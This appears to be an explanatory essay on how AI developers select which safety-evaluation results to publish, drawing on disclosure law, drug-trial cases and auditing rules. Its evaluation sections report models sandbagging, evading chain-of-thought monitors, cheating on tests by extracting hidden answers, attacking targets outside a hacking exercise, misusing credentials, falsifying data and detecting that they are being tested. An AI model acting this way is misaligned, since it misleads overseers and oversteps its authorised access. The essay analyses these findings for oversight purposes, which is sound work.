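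A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can sandbag, not that it would do so unprompted. If a model did, the developer itself would be receiving selected evidence.

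### Eleven hours or 270

Two recent evaluations show the effect of such choices because the testers published the result of every option. METR (2026), which tests AI models independently, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task didn't allow. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness.

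| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Counting cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which may be too harsh, while counting them as successes assumes that it could have. Excluding them assumes that the remaining tasks are a fair sample, but this left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

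Someone who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would place the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. The 270-hour figure alone would suggest that the model could do nearly seven weeks of full-time work on its own. The longest tasks in the test take a person about a day, so that conclusion would extrapolate far beyond anything METR measured.

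Which figure is favorable depends on the audience. A developer selling a coding tool would prefer the 270-hour figure, while one arguing that its model is too weak to be dangerous would prefer the 11.3-hour figure. METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

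OpenAI also had some control over what METR could publish. The evaluation was done under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says that it understood the review to be about confidential information and that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. There is no sign that OpenAI suppressed anything, but under this kind of arrangement, readers might not find out if a developer blocked an unfavorable conclusion.

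### 62.7% or 99.9%

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives twelve scores for one model on one benchmark, across two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort. The "Standard" harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The "Provider Adapter" keeps the model's private reasoning and summarizes long records, much as OpenAI had done in July.

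| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% is the highest of six scores, but reporting the highest makes little difference because the six average 98.3%. Choosing the best effort level matters far more with the Standard harness, where the average is 44.7%. The choice of harness has the largest effect, changing the score by 36 points at maximum effort.

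OpenAI gave the 99.9% in its launch announcement and said Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including TNW itself, then compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The nearest available figure for Sol with settings like the Provider Adapter's is the 38.3% from July, which was on a different set of games. Astra is much better than Sol by either comparison, but part of the improvement in the popular comparison came from the harness.

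Both headline numbers are correct. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings people get in its products, which supports using the higher score. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness better for comparing companies because every model faces the same conditions. It has decided to report both scores from now on. The higher score is more relevant for judging danger, since an attacker would also look for the best set-up.

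### The headline and the full card

Most readers see a summary rather than the full card, so a published result can go largely unread. One example is Astra's launch material on whether the model stays within the limits of its task.

OpenAI's launch page reports a new test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will attack something outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when tested without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. For what appears to be the same test, the system card reports 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort and 0% for Astra.

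The full card also reports a less favorable result from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise, such as trying to insert harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs.

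OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarizes the launch in seven points. One is that Astra stays within its authorized scope better than its predecessor does, but the overview doesn't mention AISI's result. A reader of the overview would therefore be more confident on this point than a reader of the card.

The two tests don't contradict each other, because they tempt the model in different ways. OpenAI cautions in the card that a rate of zero on its test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. AISI notes that Astra often suspected the environment was simulated, which would make its attacks weaker evidence about real behavior. OpenAI may have left AISI's result out of the summary because of these doubts, for lack of space, or because the result was unfavorable. The summary does include other bad news in its fifth point, which is that Astra's behavior has become harder to monitor.

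### Tests that developers drop

A developer can change its tests between models, which makes it harder to follow a risk over time. OpenAI retired several tests with Astra and gave its reasons. The last column of the table shows whether the retired tests' results had supported a claim that the model is safe.

| Retired tests | OpenAI's reason | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Two older hacking tests | Models now solve almost everything | Unfavorable |
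| Two tests of resistance to planted instructions | Models now resist almost everything | Favorable |
| Picking out proteins that bind | The test software gave away part of the answer | Favorable |
| Designing DNA sequences | Another model's predictions served as the answer key, not laboratory data | Favorable |

Dropping the hacking tests did not make Astra look safer, because OpenAI had already placed the model at its highest level of hacking ability. The protein and DNA tests are more informative. Astra scored 0.0% on the protein test, where the danger threshold was 30%, and 11.27% on the DNA test, where the threshold was 90%. OpenAI published reassuring scores from these tests one last time, partly to explain the limitations it had found in them. It says it had begun replacing the tests before it started testing Astra.

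Astra also scored below the danger threshold on all four biology tests that OpenAI now uses for its highest risk level. Three of the tests are new, and OpenAI set their thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It calls these thresholds preliminary. A threshold is more convincing if the developer sets it before seeing the scores, for the same reason that a drug trial names its primary outcome in advance.

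In several places, OpenAI also mentions results that it has but doesn't show. It ran more than 13,000 tasks to test how well Astra can control its own chain of thought, but reported only the question-and-answer portion, which it says closely matches the rest. It left out monitoring results that rested on too few cases. It says that some unfinished checkpoints worked out a hidden detail of the protein test, but gives no scores for them in that passage. Six days after release, it removed a "metric comparison plot" in order "to reduce confusion" and recorded the removal in a change log. These notes show that N is larger than K in particular places, but they don't give a total for everything OpenAI ran.

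Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies partly on comparisons between models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company reasons that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. It had already judged Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own). This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but any gap in the evidence about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5, and readers have to consult both cards to assess the argument.

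Test results can also depend on which configuration of a model the testers used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one model, and the generally available one has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology. A low score on dangerous tasks could therefore reflect those safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

Anthropic's change logs show that small details of a test can matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 corrected one description from a limit of a million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to an unlimited budget. Before the correction, readers would have thought the model had a smaller budget than it did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 added links to a separate report on the risk of sabotage. The company published that report on February 10, 2026,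 at least four days after the card. Readers of the card's first version had the test results but not this analysis of what they implied.

The two companies' risk categories also differ. OpenAI's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's evaluations of Opus 4.8 under its Responsible Scaling Policy covered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and severe misalignment. A reader couldn't compare the two sets of results test by test even if both companies published everything. These two companies' practices are also weak evidence of what the rest of the industry does.

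### Bad news that developers published

Both companies have published results that make their models look worse. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals misbehavior less often than its predecessor's did, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehavior about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. OpenAI also describes individual failures, including one in which Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking.

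Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates its alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic published two measures of how often the model recognizes that it is being tested. The commentator thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the two measures point in opposite directions and that Anthropic believes the less reassuring one. The Opus 4.6 card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports an improvement on a similar measure but adds that other analysis casts doubt on the improvement, because the model can often recognize a test without mentioning it.

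Some of these admissions weaken the favorable results in the same card, unlike the concessions in Dziuda's model, which a biased expert makes to seem honest and which don't affect the decision. If a model can tell when it is being tested, its good behavior in every other test is weaker evidence. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for OpenAI, caught it falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the same set of evaluations, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples at the two highest effort levels. Apollo therefore said that the low rate of misbehavior was not substantial evidence either way.

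A clean safety record is good evidence only if the tests would probably have caught a bad model. METR took some reassurance from incidents OpenAI had shared in which GPT-5.6 Sol concealed its misbehavior, because they suggested that the company's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. If a later model showed far fewer problems, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

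### Reasons to hold results back

Some omissions protect the public. OpenAI tests its biological safeguards against three detailed scenarios, each with a particular pathogen and attacker. It keeps the scenarios secret because they could help someone plan an attack, but it has shown them to selected outside experts.

Developers can sometimes publish a result without the dangerous details, however. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and developed working attacks on both. OpenAI reported this and how long it took (29 hours for the browser, plus 12 to adapt the attack to the official release, and under 12 for the operating system). It withheld the methods and the product names because the flaws might still be unpatched. Readers learned how dangerous the model was without learning how to repeat the attacks. The risk of misuse is therefore usually a better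 reason for withholding a method than for withholding an outcome.

Security is harder for outsiders to judge. OpenAI's public account of its safeguards summarizes an internal report that contains information attackers could use. The company's leaders relied on the full report when they approved the launch, but readers have to trust that the summary is fair.

Developers also have good reason to discard unreliable tests, since a faulty number can mislead people as much as a missing one. OpenAI had to correct Astra's HealthBench scores nearly three weeks after release because it had set up the test incorrectly. But almost every test has some flaw, and a developer may look harder for flaws when a result is unwelcome. A general rule for omitting results is therefore easier to trust than a judgment about a single result. OpenAI's rule for one group of monitoring tests was to omit results based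 on fewer than three cases of the relevant behavior, whether or not they were favorable. By contrast, readers who never saw the deleted plot can't judge whether it was confusing.

### The wider public record

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines published results from leaderboards, testing software and other sources into one database. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

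Of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party, so readers can seldom check a score against a second source. That party is usually an outsider. Results came from the developer alone for only 0.8% of pairs on safety benchmarks, compared with 12.5% on general benchmarks and 15.1% on tests of agents, which carry out tasks using tools. When more than one organization reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that such a gap can arise without anyone misreporting.

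Readers often can't tell why a gap exists, because 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues also found that, for the 180 pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none.

The database's field for a preregistration link was empty for every benchmark. This is consistent with preregistration being rare, but it is weak evidence of how rare. The database is built from published results, and Reuel and colleagues deliberately left most decisions made before a test to be recorded in separate registration systems, so a registration could exist without appearing in the database.

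The database also can't reveal tests that a developer ran and never published. It shows that reporting is incomplete, but not whether developers leave out their worst results. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate a market in which a developer's published score never falls, because a worse new result never replaces a better old one. They assumed that developers report this way and did not measure whether they do.

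Establishing strategic selection requires evidence that the missing results are worse than the published ones. Most of the tests in the table that OpenAI says it retired had favorable results, which does not fit that pattern. But these are only the removals OpenAI chose to announce, and a developer hiding bad results would not announce their removal. Turner and colleagues could compare published and unpublished results for antidepressants because the FDA already held the unpublished trials. For AI models, the same comparison would require the developer's own record of every test it ran, including the settings and checkpoint used each time.

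## When does the law treat a true but selected result as misleading?

A developer that publishes only its favorable results can break the law even if every result is true. US courts distinguish between false statements, half-truths and silence.

Suppose a developer ran eight safety tests on a model, and the model passed five and failed three. If the developer announces that the model passed all eight, the statement is false. If it publishes the five passes under the heading "Safety results" and leaves out the failures, it has probably told a half-truth, a statement that is literally true but misleading because of what it omits. If it publishes nothing about safety, lawyers call its silence a pure omission.

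### Silence and half-truths in securities law

Rule 10b-5(b), a regulation of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), applies to statements connected with buying or selling securities. It forbids false statements of important facts, as well as leaving out an important fact if the omission makes "the statements made" misleading.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) settled whether this covers silence. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a fuel oil with about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a limit of 0.5% for ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%. Moab, an investor, sued, arguing that a separate SEC rule had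 required Macquarie to report known trends likely to affect its revenue.

The justices ruled unanimously that breaking that rule was not enough to support an investor's suit under Rule 10b-5(b). The investor has to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them only that he had dessert.

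Moab and the US government argued that investors know companies must report such trends, so they take silence to mean there are none. Their argument resembles the reasoning behind unraveling. The justices replied that the rule covers only "statements made", even if the inference from silence is reasonable.

Even after the ruling, the SEC can punish a company that ignores its reporting rules. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statements companies file before selling shares to the public, also creates liability for omitting a fact "required to be stated". Legislators can therefore make silence unlawful if they first specify what a company must report. Where they haven't, a developer takes less legal risk by publishing nothing than by publishing five good results. The same incentive made promising firms go quiet in Lyon and Maxwell's model.

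Developers often publish a judgment as well as results, such as "we believe the model is safe". The leading case on such statements is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. A sincerely held opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would expect (Proskauer, *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements*, 2015). For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may imply that it has consulted a lawyer.

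The justices did not require companies to disclose every fact that counts against their opinion. In one of their examples, six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts. The company can say it believes the practice is legal without mentioning the junior lawyer's doubts. The answer would presumably be different if the six had doubts and the one approved, so a reader who knows only that one lawyer disagreed can't tell whether the omission matters.

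### One published Paxil study out of five

In June 2004, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) over selected trial results for its antidepressant Paxil, which the FDA had approved for adults but not for children. Doctors may still prescribe an approved drug for other uses, and in 2002 they wrote about 2.1 million Paxil prescriptions for children and adolescents. Dyer (2004), in *GlaxoSmithKline faces US lawsuit over concealment of trial results*, reported that this was the first such case brought by a US public authority against a drug company.

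According to the New York Attorney General's *Complaint*, GSK had completed five studies that included children or adolescents with depression and had allowed only one, study 329, to be published. The table shows what the state alleged about each study. The last column gives the share of patients with "emotional lability", a category in which GSK counted suicidal thoughts and acts along with mood swings and crying.

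| Study | Effect on depression | Emotional lability, Paxil and placebo |
|---|---|---|
| 329 (published) | Missed both primary measures, beat placebo on three of five secondary ones | 6.5% and 1.1% |
| 377 | No difference from placebo on any measure | 4.4% and 3.2% |
| 701 | Placebo did better on the primary measure | 3.6% and 1.4% |
| Extension of 329 | No difference in relapse rate | 7.7% and 3.0% |
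| 716 | Not designed to test it | 6.8%, no placebo group |

The state's case also relied on what GSK told doctors and its own sales staff. Between November 2001 and January 2003, GSK issued two letters to doctors who asked about giving Paxil to children. The letters left out study 701 and the four measures on which study 329 had failed. A memo to sales staff described the drug's effectiveness and safety in adolescents as "REMARKABLE". In an internal document from 1998, GSK said it aimed to manage the release of the data to limit commercial harm.

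Spitzer relied on a New York law against repeated or persistent business fraud, Executive Law § 63(12), whose definition of fraud includes "concealment" and "suppression" of an important fact. This gave him broader grounds to sue than an investor has under Rule 10b-5(b). He also argued that GSK had deceived doctors even if the missing studies would not have changed what they prescribed.

GSK had a serious defense, because it had given the FDA the full reports on the three placebo-controlled studies in 2002, as the state acknowledged, and had presented study 377 at a medical convention in 1999. Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005), a law firm's account sympathetic to the company, emphasizes both disclosures. But a doctor who read only the journals would have known of neither, so the dispute was partly about whether informing a regulator is enough when doctors make the decisions.

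No court answered that question, because the parties settled in August 2004. GSK paid $2.5 million, less than 5% of the $55 million the state estimated it earned in 2002 from prescriptions for young people's mood disorders. GSK called the accusations "unfounded" and said it had settled to avoid the cost of a defense, according to American Medical News (2004). It had already posted the results of its pediatric Paxil trials eight days after Spitzer sued.

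GSK's larger concession was agreeing to post summaries of all studies completed since late December 2000 in a public register. According to Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure*, GSK also had to post older studies if they were likely to matter to a doctor's judgment. The settlement gave doctors a list of trials to check published articles against, but it covered only one company.

British prosecutors investigated whether GSK had delayed telling the UK regulator about Paxil's risks to young people. They decided not to bring charges because the laws in effect at the time were too weak to give a realistic prospect of conviction, according to Pink Sheet's *Paxil Settlement Requires Disclosure Of Early Phase Research*.

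### A subgroup found on the third attempt

The Harkonen case concerned a choice among the results of a single clinical trial. W. Scott Harkonen was chief executive of InterMune, which sold the drug Actimmune. In 2002 the company finished testing it as a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The figures below come from the prosecution's account in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2013).

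Before seeing the data, InterMune had named one primary endpoint, ten secondary endpoints and eight exploratory ones. The primary endpoint was survival without worsening lung function. Its p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the drug has no effect, was 0.52, far above the usual limit of 0.05. All ten secondary endpoints were also above the limit. The closest one mentioned in the brief was overall survival, ranked seventh, with 40% fewer deaths on the drug and a p-value of 0.084.

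InterMune's statistician then looked at survival among patients with relatively good lung function and got a p-value of 0.024. Harkonen had him divide the patients into mild, moderate and severe cases, and then combine the mild and moderate ones. In this combined group, 6 of 126 patients on Actimmune had died (4.8%), compared with 21 of 128 on placebo (16.4%), with a p-value of 0.004. Among the severe cases, the death rate was higher on Actimmune than on placebo.

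InterMune announced in a press release that Actimmune "Reduces Mortality by 70% in Patients with Mild to Moderate Disease". The release disclosed that the trial had missed its primary endpoint, but not that it had also missed its secondary endpoints or that the company had defined the successful subgroup after seeing the data. Harkonen also had staff send the FDA only some of the subgroup analyses, because he didn't want the company to look like it was searching for a better result.

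An expert witness compared such a result to a marksman's hit, which means little until one knows how many shots the marksman took. A crude correction multiplies the p-value by the number of analyses. Counting only the three subgroup analyses gives 0.012, which is still significant. Adding the 19 planned endpoints brings the count to 22 and the corrected p-value to 0.088, which is no longer significant. Even 22 may be too low, since InterMune could have drawn the subgroup boundaries in many other places.

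A jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud and acquitted him of misbranding the drug. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, including six months of home confinement, and fined him $20,000. Prosecutors wanted a harsher sentence, but the judge found they had not identified an actual victim.

In *United States v. W. Harkonen* (2013), the Ninth Circuit upheld Harkonen's conviction and sentence. It held that a misleading statement can be fraudulent even if it is not "literally false". The judges said the trial was about how Harkonen had presented the results, not about his statistical methods. A former InterMune statistician had testified that analyses of this kind are good science for generating hypotheses, but that he "winced" at the press release because it overstated how conclusive they were.

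Some scientists thought the precedent was dangerous. Grens's *Criminal Hype* quotes the Stanford biostatistician Steven Goodman as saying that the same rule might put a sizable share of scientists in jail. Error Statistics' *Bad statistics* (2012) accepts that reporting a result found through a search as if researchers had planned it can mislead, but questions whether bad statistics should be a crime. Stanford Law School's *U.S. v. Harkonen* (2013) replies that the jury had to find an intent to defraud, so disagreement about interpreting data would not have been enough to convict.

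The evidence of intent was unusually strong. Witnesses said Harkonen had promised to "cut that data and slice it" until he got the result he wanted, and had kept his clinical staff from reading the release before it went out. This makes the case less of a threat to ordinary researchers, but it also means that prosecutors could rarely build a similar case from published results alone. The case did not fully test the scientific question, because Harkonen's lawyers submitted their most helpful expert statements only after the verdict, at sentencing. The appeal ruling is not binding precedent.

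President Trump pardoned Harkonen in January 2021 (Law360, *Trump's Final Pardons Erase High-Profile Health Convictions*). A Delaware judge ruled that the pardon did not erase the conviction (Mealey's, *Presidential Pardon Doesn't Erase Drug Exec Harkonen's Wire Fraud Conviction*, 2023), so Harkonen could not make his former company and its insurer pay for his defense.

### What AI developers have to report

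Several newer laws apply specifically to developers of the most capable AI models. Three of them show how far a duty to report can reach:

| Law | What the public gets | Misleading omissions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Covered if they make a statement about catastrophic risk materially misleading | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Summaries, largely on California's model | Largely as in California | January 1, 2027 |
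| EU AI Act and code of practice | At most a summary | Fines for incomplete or misleading answers to the regulator | August 2, 2025 (fines from August 2, 2026) |

California's law requires a large AI developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments under that framework and their results. A failed assessment is a result, so omitting it could break the law even if nobody was misled, much as under Section 11(a). But the law doesn't define how complete a summary must be, and it doesn't require the developer to include tests it ran outside the framework.

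No California agency automatically receives the full file. The state's Office of Emergency Services gets summaries of assessments about the developer's internal use of its models. If a developer redacts a published document, for instance to protect trade secrets, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The ban on misleading statements doesn't cover statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable under the circumstances.

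New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It expressly prohibited knowingly making materially misleading "omissions" in the required documents, and it required developers to keep records of specific tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Lawmakers later amended the act to bring it closer to California's.

The EU's system gives more information to the regulator than to the public. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them and document the results, and the European Commission's AI Office can demand the documentation. A developer that replies with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

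Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it give the AI Office a report on each such model, with evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, a developer can't pick only the most reassuring answers from a test, but it could still choose which tests to treat as relevant. The code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

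### Proving that three missing failures matter

Return to the developer that published five accurate passes and withheld three failures. Under Rule 10b-5(b), its liability depends heavily on the words around the results:

| What the developer publishes | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "The model passed every safety test we ran" | False |
| "Our safety results", followed by the five passes | Half-truth, if readers would take the five as the whole record or a fair sample |
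| "The model passed these five of the tests we ran" | Harder to challenge, because it reveals that there were others |
| "We believe the model is safe" | Misleading if the failures undermine the basis that readers would assume |
| Nothing | Pure omission |

An investor who sues must prove that the statement was misleading and that the missing results were material, meaning that a reasonable investor would think they significantly changed the overall picture. The investor must also prove that the developer intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless. Finally, the investor must have relied on the statement and lost money because of it. US law requires the investor to set out specific facts in the complaint, usually before seeing any of the developer's files.

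California's attorney general could bring a case without proving reliance or loss. The attorney general could show either that the failures came from assessments under the developer's framework and were missing from the summary, or that the developer made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The developer could answer the second claim by arguing that it had acted reasonably and in good faith. The AI Office could request the results and penalize an incomplete reply, but it would need some way to tell that the reply was incomplete.

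Suppose a former employee reveals the three failures but doesn't know how many other tests the developer ran. With the pass rates used earlier, 80% for a safe model and 40% for an unsafe one, the five published passes make a reader 97% sure that the model is safe. The full record could support very different conclusions:

| Tests run | Passed | Failed | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
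| 8 | 5 | 3 | 54% |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 83% |
| 13 | 10 | 3 | 97% |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | Under 0.1% |

If the developer ran only eight tests, the omission made a nearly even chance look like near certainty. If it ran thirteen and passed the other five, the complete record is slightly more reassuring than the published one, and the developer can argue that it left out nothing important. The claimant therefore needs N, the total number of tests, as well as proof that the failures happened. The developer's argument works only if all the tests address the same question. If one of the failures showed that the model could help build a biological weapon, that failure would be material no matter how many hacking tests the model passed.

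Intent is difficult to prove for a similar reason. A developer that discarded three of its eight results looks as if it was hiding something if all three were unfavorable. A developer that discarded thirty of sixty, three of them unfavorable, can more easily claim that it was removing unreliable tests. Prosecutors could reconstruct InterMune's search because the trial's protocol listed its endpoints and the company's statistician testified about the later analyses. An AI developer may have no such protocol, and its lawyers could dispute what counts as a separate test.

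## Which rules would let readers correct for selection?

A rule that applies before testing starts could supply the N that a claimant in court may lack, or make it unnecessary.

### Requiring more results

The simplest rule would raise K, the number of results a developer must publish. In the experiment by Farina and colleagues, senders with many results filled their slots with good ones anyway, so a small requirement would change little, but a large one can work. The table shows how sure a reader who knows N should be that the model is safe, assuming that every published result is a pass, the prior odds are even, and the pass rates are those used earlier (80% for a safe model, 40% for an unsafe one).

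| Passes published | 40 tests run | 80 tests run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 59% | 50% |
| 20 | 89% | 50% |
| 25 | 99.7% | 51% |

An unsafe model passes at least 20 of 40 tests only 13% of the time, so a rule requiring 20 passes would expose most unsafe models. But if the developer ran 80 tests, even an unsafe model would almost always pass at least 20. Doubling the number of trials would be very expensive for a drug company, while an AI developer may need only a little more computing time. Regulators could instead require a share of all results, such as half, but to enforce that they would have to know N, the total number of tests run.

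### Fixing the list of tests

Regulators can make N irrelevant by choosing the tests themselves. If they choose five tests and require the developer to report all five results, a reader who sees five passes can be 97% sure that the model is safe, no matter how many other tests the developer ran in private.

This works only if the developer gets just one attempt at each test. Suppose the developer can run each test three times, with independent attempts, and report the best result. An unsafe model then passes a given test 78% of the time and a safe one 99%, so five passes make the reader only 76% sure that the model is safe. The rule therefore has to specify the test, the set-up and which attempt counts.

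Developers can also train a model to pass a list of tests they know in advance. A regulator can reduce this problem by keeping a large bank of tests and drawing five at random once the developer has finished the model. The list may still omit a danger nobody expected, and the developer's own tests may be the first to reveal it, so a fixed list can't replace access to those tests.

### Registering tests in advance

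Registration lets readers see how many results the sender holds. If a developer has registered 40 tests and published five results, readers can count the other 35 and treat them as failures.

Developers are unlikely to register voluntarily. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) models a drug company that can run a trial of a drug already on sale. The trial may show that the drug is as good as a rival's, show that it is worse, or be inconclusive. If the company registers the trial and then publishes nothing, doctors suspect a bad result. If it doesn't register the trial and publishes nothing, doctors can't tell whether it ran one. Registering brings no advantage, so voluntary registers have no effect in the model.

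Medical journals could refuse unregistered trials, but AI developers publish on their own websites, where no editor can reject unregistered results. Readers could apply the same rule by giving no weight to those results, but many participants in the disclosure experiments were not that skeptical.

Late registration is also harder to detect for software tests. A clinical trial enrolls patients over months, so enrollment dates can reveal that it began before it was registered. An AI developer could run a test in private, register it an hour later if the model passed, and run it again for the record. An evaluator could prevent this by keeping the questions secret until the developer has registered.

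Maziarz argues in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that registration makes it harder for scientists to suppress null findings or search for a favorable analysis, but leaves their incentives unchanged. Felgenhauer (2021) argues in *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* that a sender who can no longer search for a good result may fake one, which is even more harmful. This risk is a reason to check the records behind a registered result, not to abandon registration.

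### Keeping a complete log

Software could automatically log every run, including those the developer never meant to publish. An outside auditor could then compare a sample of the logged runs with the published report.

Suppose a log holds 60 runs, six of which are failures that the developer left out of its report. The auditor draws ten runs at random. The chance of missing all six failures is

(54 ÷ 60) × (53 ÷ 59) × … × (45 ÷ 51) = 0.32

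so the auditor finds at least one about 68% of the time. Drawing five runs would give a 42% chance, and drawing twenty would give 92%. One discovery is enough, because the auditor can then demand the whole log.

The 68% chance applies only if the failures are in the log. If the developer has deleted them, 54 runs remain, and the auditor has no chance of finding a withheld failure even by reading every one. The auditor can't tell an honest log from an edited one, because both yield a clean sample. Suppose half of all developers have withheld six failures and the other half have withheld nothing. The table shows how strongly a clean sample of ten then indicates that a developer has withheld nothing.

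| Share of withholding developers that also edit the log | Chance that a developer with a clean audit withheld nothing |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Half | 60% |
| All | 50% |

If every developer with something to hide also edits its log, the audit tells readers nothing.

To check for missing log entries, the auditor has to start from a record the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's list of computing jobs. If 60 test jobs are on that list and six of them are missing from the log, an auditor who looks up ten at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one of the six. This works less well for small tests, because a developer can run a few hundred questions inside a larger job.

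When tests are easy to run, senders can run more of them, which also makes withheld failures harder to find by random sampling. If six failures sit among 600 runs, a sample of ten has only about a 10% chance of including one, and the auditor would need to draw 104 runs to raise that chance to 68%. However, software could compare every logged score with the published report and leave the auditor to read the runs that require judgment.

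### Letting the receiver choose what to check

Random checks are useful even when a regulator can verify only one result. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who must accept or refuse a request and can check only one of the facts behind it. In one of their examples, three facts can each be good or bad, with all eight combinations equally likely, and the request deserves acceptance if at least two are good.

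For example, say a model deserves approval if it passes at least two of three safety tests. If the developer chooses which one result to show, a single pass is enough to win approval, so the regulator wrongly approves the three combinations of results with only one pass. The regulator does better by considering only the first two tests and requiring a pass on either, which reduces the wrongly approved combinations to two.

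Under the best rule, the developer names two tests that the model passed, and the regulator checks one at random. A developer with two passes always succeeds, but one with a single pass also has to name a failed test, and the regulator catches the failure half the time. The average number of mistakes falls to 1.5, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better.

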